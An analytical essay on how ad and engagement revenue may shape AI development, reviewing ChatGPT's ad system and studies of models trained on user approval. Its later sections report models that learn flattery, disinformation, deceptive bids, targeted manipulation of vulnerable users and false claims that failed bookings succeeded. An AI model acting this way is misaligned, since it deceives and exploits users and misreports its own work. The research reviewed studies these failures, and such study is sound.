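*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a purpose-built language model that works out what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad. According to OpenAI, advertisers in most campaigns either pay for each click or have the system look for users likely to take an action, such as buying something. Tracking code on the advertiser's website can report which users went on to buy.

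Online auctions in which advertisers bid for an outcome, such as a click, usually rank ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of that outcome. Suppose two companies want to show an ad to someone planning a trip to Lisbon. A hotel bids $2 for a click and has a 3% chance of getting one, so its ad is worth 6 cents. A luggage maker bids $5 but has only a 1% chance, so its ad is worth 5 cents, and the hotel wins. The platform earns more if it predicts clicks better or makes them more likely.

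This changes the incentive described earlier, where advertising revenue rose with every hour of conversation. An hour spent discussing a breakup may produce no clicks. According to AdExchanger, OpenAI estimates that around 20% of users' questions have direct commercial intent. The other 80% can still be valuable, because someone who asks when to visit the Alps may soon want a hotel. Long conversations help OpenAI learn what people might buy, but it earns ad revenue mostly by changing what users do, which is closer to persuasion than to engagement.

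Later formats may strengthen that reward. OpenAI has been testing ads that open a conversation with an agent that could draw on a firm's current prices and stock, according to *OpenAI Is Testing Ads That Open a Conversation*, a post by the marketing agency Saffron Edge. Only a limited group of advertisers had access. OpenAI has also partnered with Smartly, an advertising technology firm that already provides shopping agents for ads on Meta's platforms. Emarketer's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* repeats Smartly's claim that these agents produce five times as many sales as Meta's basic ads. Smartly benefits from reporting a high number, and people who choose to chat with a shopping agent may already have been keener to buy. But if conversation sells even twice as well as a link, OpenAI has a strong reason to work on AI that sells through conversation.

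It is unclear how well ChatGPT's current ads work. Days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion run rate, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI cites an online shop whose sales from the ads were three times what it spent on them. At that rate, a shop that keeps less than 33 cents of each dollar of sales would lose money unless the customers came back.

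### What one user is worth

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year works out to at most $2 per user, or $3 at the Cyber Monday pace. In January, the three consumer plans cost $8, $20 and $200 a month, according to PPC Land.

| User | Revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Average weekly user, from ads | about $2 |
| Go subscriber | $96, plus ads |
| Plus subscriber | $240 |
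| Pro subscriber | $2,400 |

OpenAI would earn more from new Plus subscriptions by fewer than 1% of its weekly users than it does from all its ads. On these numbers, it should care much more about whether a model is worth $20 a month to users than about whether the model sells advertisers' products.

The average is a little misleading because it includes paying customers, who see no ads, and people in countries where OpenAI doesn't sell ads. If only half of weekly users see ads, each of them brings in $4. Most free users may never pay $240 a year for a chatbot, in which case OpenAI has to choose between earning $4 from each of them and earning nothing. A company can sell subscriptions to some users and show ads to the rest, as the pricing models predicted.

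Meta earned about $48 from ads in 2024 for each of the 3.35 billion people who used its apps on a typical day. A daily user of social media is worth more than a weekly user of a chatbot, but Meta's figure is high enough to suggest that ad revenue per chatbot user could grow a lot.

### Research responds to expected revenue

Inventors care about what a technology will earn when it is ready, so current revenue may be a poor guide to what they work on. American drug companies, for example, responded to the ageing of the baby boomers 10 to 20 years in advance. Axios reports that OpenAI aims to earn $100 billion from advertising by 2030, which is twice its present revenue from all sources. With two billion weekly users, OpenAI would need to earn $50 from each, about what Meta earns per daily user.

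OpenAI would have to multiply its ad revenue by about 2.5 every year for four years to get there from the $2.5 billion it had planned for 2026. The run rate grew twentyfold between March and November, but from almost nothing. Battelle, who wrote a book about Google's rise, doesn't think OpenAI is repeating that history, though he thinks it clearly hopes to (*Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, 2026).

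Even a doubtful forecast can justify a lot of research. If managers see a one-in-five chance of earning $100 billion and otherwise expect nothing, the expected revenue is $20 billion, ten times what the ads earned before the holidays. A company that considered only its current revenue would put far too few people on advertising.

But expectations for business revenue have risen too. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in a single quarter, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's third quarter disappointing because revenue grew by "only" 45%. Research would shift toward ads only if their expected profits rose relative to those from coding and office work. OpenAI has set a goal for advertising but hasn't published a matching forecast for the rest of its business, so the goal doesn't show whether this is happening. OpenAI also needs investors, which gives it a reason to set ambitious goals.

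OpenAI's finances might matter more than its forecast. Its revenue was flat for two months, about 20% below internal expectations, and it expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, according to reports collected by Forlini. When asked about this, OpenAI pointed to the rapid growth of advertising and the promise of its cybersecurity products. A company under this pressure may favour whatever raises revenue soonest, and showing existing users more ads can do that faster than releasing a new model.

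In Acemoglu's theory, the markup, or profit margin on each sale, matters as well as the size of the market. Meta's operating profit was 42% of its revenue in 2024. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, according to Landymore. These figures suggest that a mature advertising business is more profitable than selling AI, but they don't measure the markup. Operating profit subtracts the cost of research, which is very large at young AI companies, and the markup doesn't. A fair comparison would set the cost of answering one more free user's question against what advertisers pay, and the cost of one more coding task against what the customer pays. The companies don't publish the figures needed for either calculation.

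### What the companies have promised

In the last of its five advertising principles, OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. In the other four, it says that ads fund wider access and don't influence answers, and promises to keep conversations private from advertisers and to let users turn off personalisation.

These promises leave OpenAI some leeway. The company has reserved the right to support "additional formats, objectives and buying models", which Battelle regards as a very large loophole. PPC Land interprets the January announcement as a commitment to keep the Plus and Pro plans free of ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes a narrower promise that some ad-free plan will always exist.

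In *Claude is a space to think* (2026), Anthropic explained why it refuses to carry ads in Claude. People tell Claude about sensitive matters, and the company thinks even ads clearly separated from the conversation would be out of place. It also argues that advertising would create an incentive to get people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, when the most useful conversation may be short. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something.

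Anthropic's refusal to run ads may be sincere, but it costs the company little at present. MediaPost cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT. If the ratio of Claude users to ChatGPT users were the same worldwide, and Claude earned as much per user from ads as ChatGPT does, ads would bring in about $300 million a year, less than 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue.

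Anyone with an account can check some of these promises, such as whether ads are labeled and which plans show them. The promise that ads don't influence answers is harder to test. Researchers could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, and count how often the chatbot recommends an advertiser to each group. If it recommends a particular hotel chain in 20% of answers to ad-free accounts, they would need about 290 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% in the accounts with ads. They would need about 6,500 from each to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 22%.

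That test would fail completely if OpenAI trained one model to favour advertisers and used it for every plan, because both groups' answers would change together. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't detect such subtle changes without access to the training data or methods. Researchers could compare answers from before and after a hotel chain began advertising, but the recommendations might have changed for other reasons, such as new reviews.

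Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI optimises for the time users spend on its products, because they don't know what the company rewards in post-training or which measures decide its A/B tests. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. But the company chose those measures, and users who overrate ads would have no reason to dismiss them.

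Anthropic's basic promise about advertising is easier to verify because the company sold shares to the public in November and now has to publish its accounts, so substantial advertising revenue would be hard to hide. The accounts won't show whether it trains Claude to keep subscribers from leaving, which could be profitable even without ads.

### Where research effort has gone

Companies don't publish research budgets in enough detail to show directly whether research has followed revenue. Meta spent about $44 billion on research and development in 2024 and Alphabet about $49 billion, but neither divides the total between recommending videos, placing ads and building general models. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives an estimate of more than $9 billion for OpenAI's computing in 2025, also without a breakdown by purpose. Counts of papers or patents would be poor measures too, because AI companies keep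 secret much of what they know about training their best models. The available evidence is mostly about results rather than spending.

Companies that rely on advertising have put serious research into engagement. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta describe a recommendation system with 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It treats a person's past clicks and views as a sequence and predicts what comes next, much as a language model does with words. In randomised tests on users, it improved the measures the team tracked by 12.4%. *PLUM* (2025), from Google, adapts a pre-trained language model to recommend YouTube videos. *RankMixer* (2025), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, reports that a larger ranking model increased the number of days people used the company's apps and the time they spent on them.

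Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in July 2025 that better recommendations had increased time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in one quarter. He said a new AI model for ads had also increased purchases and other responses to ads by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. The market size effect gives Meta good reason to pursue gains of this size. A 2% rise in its 2024 advertising revenue would be worth $3.2 billion a year, more than ChatGPT's advertising business was earning before the holidays.

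Anthropic has gone in a very different direction, releasing Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and an agent for office work in January 2026. Rijo reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor. Anthropic charges for usage, which can reward padding, but its customers can apparently compare prices well enough to make efficiency worth researching.

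The pattern across companies fits the theory that research follows revenue. Meta earns almost all its revenue from ads and has improved its recommendations, while Anthropic earns nothing from ads and has improved its coding agents. OpenAI and Google sell to both markets and work on both kinds of product. But a handful of companies is weak evidence, and research priorities could determine revenue instead. A company whose founders care about programming will probably build good programming tools and then find customers for them.

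*PLUM* also shows why research spending would be hard to divide by purpose, even with full access to the accounts. Google paid to pre-train a general language model that can both write code and help YouTube hold people's attention, so assigning the cost to either purpose would be arbitrary.

### Does coding show that research follows demand?

Businesses pay large sums for coding, so progress there fits the prediction of directed technical change. That progress also counts against the claim that profit pushes AI in general toward engagement. Companies that sell models get their largest and fastest-growing revenue from people who want work done, and if research follows that money, it goes to useful work.

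The timing is less clear. Anthropic earned only $386 million in 2024, before it released Claude Code, and the large increase in revenue came afterwards. Expected revenue may have motivated the research, or the research may have succeeded for other reasons and created the market. Economists studied vaccine laws and ageing populations to separate these two explanations, but there is no equally clean test for coding agents.

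Coding may also have advanced quickly because it is technically easy to improve. Acemoglu's model multiplies the ease of discoveries by the profit they bring. If discoveries in coding are three times as easy as in engagement and earn twice as much, and the fields are equally advanced, the return is six times as high. The same would be true if discoveries were twice as easy and earned three times as much, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the amount of research alone.

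Ease of testing probably matters a lot. A computer can check code, so a developer can reward a model for millions of correct attempts without asking a person to judge any of them. A test of engagement needs real users and usually lasts days. Meta's team went through only fifteen versions of its chatbot characters, whereas a coding model can attempt more problems than that in a minute.

AI systems have improved dramatically at both coding and mathematics, although mathematics has few paying customers. They now solve problems that professional mathematicians had left open. If demand alone determined progress, mathematics would have lagged far behind coding. But mathematical work is easy to check, and companies may value it as publicity or because it teaches a model to reason in ways that help with paid work. Even so, progress in mathematics suggests that easy checking and prestige can attract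 research without much direct revenue.

Many parents would pay for an AI tutor that reliably improved their children's education, so if AI tutoring improves slowly, the reason may be that results take years to measure rather than that demand is lacking. Advertisers can test their work much faster, because they see clicks within seconds and purchases perhaps within a few days.

Revenue also understates the demand for coding models, because AI companies use them internally. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A better coding model speeds up its maker's research even if no customer pays for it. It could also speed up research on engagement, since the engineers who build recommendation systems and ad auctions write code too.

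## What happens to a model trained to win engagement, approval or sales?

A company that records clicks, ratings or purchases can use them to train its model as well as to measure its success. It scores each reply by how people reacted, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If people reward flattery or false claims, training will tend to produce more of them, even if nobody asked for them.

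### From a click to a training signal

Chai Research's 2023 test is an early public example. Irvine and colleagues took 50 million partial conversations from the company's app and labelled each chatbot reply by what the user did next. One rule counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least one or two more messages. Another counted it as good unless the user asked for a replacement. A third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. The first two kinds of label cost almost nothing to collect, because users produced them by chatting.

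The researchers used these labels to train the app's scoring model, which estimates the chance that a reply will earn a good label:

$$R(r_i)=P(y_i=1\mid r_i,\ \text{conversation so far})$$

Here $r_i$ is the reply, and $y_i$ is 1 if the label is good and 0 if it is bad. The app showed whichever of four candidate replies had the highest $R$.

A company can change a chatbot's behaviour a lot without retraining it, by generating several candidate replies and showing users the one that a scoring model rates highest. Suppose that one reply in ten flatters the user, and that the scoring model always scores flattering replies highest. With four candidates, the chance that at least one is flattering is $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, so users see flattery in about a third of replies instead of a tenth. If the company then trains the chatbot to imitate the selected replies and again selects from four candidates,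 the share rises to 81%.

In Chai's test, rewarding replies that users didn't replace retained more people than rewarding longer conversations did. A scoring model that required both did best, raising thirty-day retention by 30.3%. Ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a scoring model ten times the size added about 5. The benefit of more data favours companies that already have many users.

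Chai measured only what users did. Its test shows that a company can train for engagement cheaply, but not whether the replies became less honest or worse for users.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for those side effects in two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in every case.

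A model wrote two versions of a text for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character explained what they thought of the two versions and picked one.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, and throws the other version away. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each member of the audience thought:

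$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi_\theta(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2)$$

Training minimizes this quantity. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}$ is the penalty from rejection fine-tuning, $a$ is the source, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two versions. The last term falls when the model $\pi_\theta$ gives a higher probability to the thoughts $t_i$ that the audience expressed. The weight on this task, $\lambda$, is set to 1.

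On 1,024 new sources for each task, the trained models usually beat the originals, though not by much. The largest gain was for Qwen's social media posts after text feedback, which won 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Llama's sales pitches won 56.3% after rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou call this a 6.3% increase in sales, though nobody bought anything. GPT-4o then checked the texts for five kinds of harmful content, with these results:

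| Share of texts with the problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Relative change, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | +11.9% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
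| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% | +39.8% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from about 17 to about 49 posts in 1,024. The test counts any number that does not appear in the source as disinformation. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The test would also count a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere.

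Some of the smaller changes may be noise. The 14% rise in misrepresentation by Llama amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the runs it flagged 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third. The paper's summary also pairs results from different experiments. The 6.3% gain in sales came from rejection fine-tuning, while the 14% rise in misrepresentation came from text feedback.

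El and Zou describe their results as a bargain in which a model gains an advantage over competitors by behaving worse. Two of their results don't fit. After training, Qwen's sales pitches won at most 50.5% of comparisons yet contained more misrepresentation, while Llama's posts won more often and contained fewer invented numbers. They compared each trained model only with its original, not with a copy trained on randomly chosen texts, so some of the harm might come from fine-tuning itself rather than from optimizing for the audience's approval.

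A repeat of the experiment used audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models won by larger margins, but the harms were less consistent. Populist language and misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons. Harm on the other three measures fell in seven of twelve comparisons.

El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the share predicted using simulated buyers. The significance test treats every choice as independent, but each person made about 24, so the result is less certain than it looks. The experiment also doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches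 in particular.

Each training run took one to two hours on a single chip, so a marketing firm could do this without help from an AI company. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

### Training on a thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) simulated a company that repeatedly retrains its chatbot on users' ratings. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, simulated users approved or disapproved of the chatbot's replies. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

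The simulated users rewarded some harmful behaviour, and the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or commit violence. It left out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try smoking, and agreed with extreme political opinions. In another test, the booking system failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket. After training, the chatbot often told the user that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip by mentioning the weather in New York.

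Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers ran a version of the therapy test in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to identify those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed these direct clues.

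Such selective harm is hard to find by sampling conversations. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2% of users, a tester who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harm. Standard tests are even less likely to find it because their questions rarely describe a vulnerable user. When Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original model.

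Safeguards worked only partly. The researchers mixed ordinary safety training into every round, but it made little difference even when it supplied up to 75% of the data. It improved the model's scores on the standard tests, however, which could give a company false confidence. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

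Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users. A model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations has detailed information about the user who will rate it. The features that let it adapt to that user's needs can also help it learn what the user will wrongly approve of.

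### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem with real users when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

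OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the total reward is

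$$(1-w)\times\text{quality}+w\times\text{approval}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model's reward is a weighted average of quality and approval, with weight $w$ on approval. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply earns the higher reward when $w$ is 0.2 (0.74 to 0.66), but the flattering one does when $w$ is 0.4 (0.72 to 0.68). A fairly small change in the weights can therefore reverse which reply the model learns to give, though OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

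OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results on its standard tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

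OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over bad behaviour even if users preferred the new model. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

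### How OpenAI used engagement

Later reporting gives return visits a larger role than OpenAI's own account did. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had narrowed many candidate updates to a few and A/B tested them on users. Four employees said users preferred the replies of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway. Engagement can therefore shape a model through A/B tests even if it is not a training reward.

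Restoring the earlier version didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a March update, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though such cases can't show how many crises the chatbot caused. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because they are such a small share of users, their ratings would barely change an average satisfaction score.

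GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange." One goal was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than the April mistake, because OpenAI already knew what excessive agreement could do. But the goal doesn't show that OpenAI went back to the same training method, since it could also have met the goal by making the product more useful.

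Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe that method in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization." Early versions that relied heavily on it didn't improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using it because users liked the results, although some colleagues had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

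OpenAI directed post-training work toward a method that made its chatbot more popular without making it much better at science. The article doesn't give the number of researchers or the amount of computing power, so we can't tell whether other research suffered. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. That could mean relying more on user ratings, or learning to ignore the ones that reward flattery.

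OpenAI corrected the April update within days because users complained publicly. Slower or rarer harms are more likely to reach a company through the courts and regulators. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and in June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating it over user safety and other matters (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

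### Larger models and safer training

Larger models can also become more deceptive when they compete for customers. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each model had a private description of what its firm could really do, and GPT-4o played a client who saw only the bids. After competing, a model analyzed the result and rewrote its own instructions.

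Even before this revision, and without permission to deceive, the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single bids. When deception was allowed, one revision raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview from 12% to 56%, and its false claims became more frequent. Ying and colleagues also found that the models drifted toward deception when they revised their instructions without guidance. Honest strategies were less likely to carry over to new contracts.

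This experiment supports El and Zou's general concern but doesn't replicate their result, because the models changed their instructions rather than their parameters. The client also couldn't check claims. Real clients can ask for references and refuse to pay, which makes lying less profitable.

It is less clear how to train a model that satisfies users without flattering or misleading them. Leaving user ratings out of training may not be enough. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before any training on feedback, and another that did not find it in OpenAI's base models. If models already learn some flattery by imitating human writing, feedback may amplify it.

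*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes adding a label to each prompt that tells the model how easily its evaluator can be swayed. The model judges whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem is right, and during training it earns some reward simply for agreeing. After training, the researchers set the label to zero, a level the model has never seen, hoping it will connect agreement with suggestible evaluators and stop agreeing automatically. A company would find this harder with real customers, because it would have to know which of them had approved of a reply for the wrong reasons.

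Llama's social media posts are a modest reason for optimism, since they became more popular with both simulated audiences while containing fewer invented numbers. Nobody has explained why Llama's posts improved in accuracy while Qwen's got worse, though Llama started with far more invented numbers and so had more room to improve.

### From simulated audiences to commercial products

A simulated audience may prefer a text because it resembles what the simulating model would have written. El and Zou's test with people makes this less worrying for sales, but they ran no such test for speeches or posts. The simulated buyer also made only one choice and never saw the product. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer who received a plastic case might return it and leave a bad review. Unlike training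 on clicks, training on purchases minus returns would penalise such a claim.

The result from Williams and colleagues depends less on a realistic audience, because their chatbot found the susceptible users even when there were very few. They assume that some people give high ratings to replies that harm them, and that the chatbot has enough information to recognise those people. Both assumptions seem plausible for an assistant with a long memory. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual questions and code.

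Experiments on small models can show that a harm is possible, but not how often it would occur in a commercial product. Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which makes it less likely that only the smallest models are affected. A larger model might be better at recognising vulnerable users, but also at following an instruction not to exploit them. Commercial developers reward accuracy and safety as well as approval, and they test their models before release. These precautions can fail, as they did with the GPT-4o update, though OpenAI noticed the problem within two days.

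A company could measure the effect much more directly by training two copies of a commercial model that differ only in the weight on user feedback. It could then compare how often each copy flatters people or makes false claims, with separate results for vulnerable users. OpenAI's accounts of the April update don't include such a comparison.

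## Do users want flattering AI, and does competition supply it?

Users complained about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, yet OpenAI had released it partly because the people who tested it liked it. Competition could therefore discourage companies from removing flattery, if doing so would lose them customers to rivals that keep it, or push them to reduce it, if it makes their chatbots less useful.

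### The case that flattery sells

The best-known evidence that flattery attracts users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but eleven AI models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

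The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot, over eight rounds of messages. After an approving chat, they felt 25% more in the right than after a disapproving one (about one point on a seven-point scale) and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (about half a point). The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

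Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because it attracts users and training on their ratings reinforces it.

However, the live chats in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified with one instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Most people would rather return to a chatbot that approves of them than to one that condemns them, but that doesn't mean they prefer flattery to a balanced answer. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

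### Weeks of use

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People with the sycophantic chatbot spent just as much time with other people as those with the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their real-world social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, but the study lasted only three weeks. Participants consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the others, and felt more understood by it as the weeks went on.

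In a separate experiment, 500 people talked with all three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. The preference for flattery therefore persists when a neutral alternative is available, at least for personal problems and after three exchanges of messages.

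Ratings from a first conversation can still mislead a company about what customers will like later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied a related trait they call relationship-seeking, in which a chatbot jokes, displays emotion and shows a personal interest in the user. They made warmer and colder versions of Llama 3.1 by adjusting its internal activity, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

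In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. They never found the warmer versions more helpful. Yet they felt about 6 points sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended, and this difference grew over the month. A company that chose between versions by first-day ratings would overestimate how much people enjoy warmth a month later, and one that looked only at return visits might not notice the declining enjoyment, because attachment could keep people coming back.

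Moderately warm versions were the most popular. People liked them better than the cold ones, but also better than the warmest.

### Thirty decisions and a no-chat control

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked whether a flattering chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Each of their 1,510 American participants faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, mostly from economics, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money and what a company will earn next year.

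Participants first said which way they were leaning, such as toward sending the stranger little or a substantial amount. They made some decisions without any chat. Before others, they talked for about three minutes with either a baseline chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT or a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both were sycophantic. The user's leaning was supported by 62% of the arguments the baseline chatbot raised and 77% of those the more sycophantic version raised.

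To measure the effect, Conlon and Schwardmann estimated

$$\text{choice}=\alpha+\beta_0U+\beta_1TU+\beta_2T(1-U)$$

Here $U$ is 1 for people leaning toward the higher option and 0 for the rest, and $T$ is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot. The chat changes the distance between the two groups by $\beta_1-\beta_2$, which would be positive if the chatbot pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. With the baseline chatbot, people leaning toward the higher option chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than they would have without a chat, and people leaning toward the lower option chose 0.10 higher. This brought the groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together, which is about a fifth of the 1.03 that separated them without a chat.

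Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% wrongly predicted that the groups would move apart. The estimated effect depends somewhat on three tasks that offered only two options, where any random change of mind brings the groups together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' confidence in those choices instead of the choices themselves, the effect fell to 0.13, still well above zero.

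With the more sycophantic chatbot, the groups moved only 0.03 standard deviations closer, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The extra flattery cancelled the benefit of the advice, but it didn't make people more extreme than they would have been with no advice.

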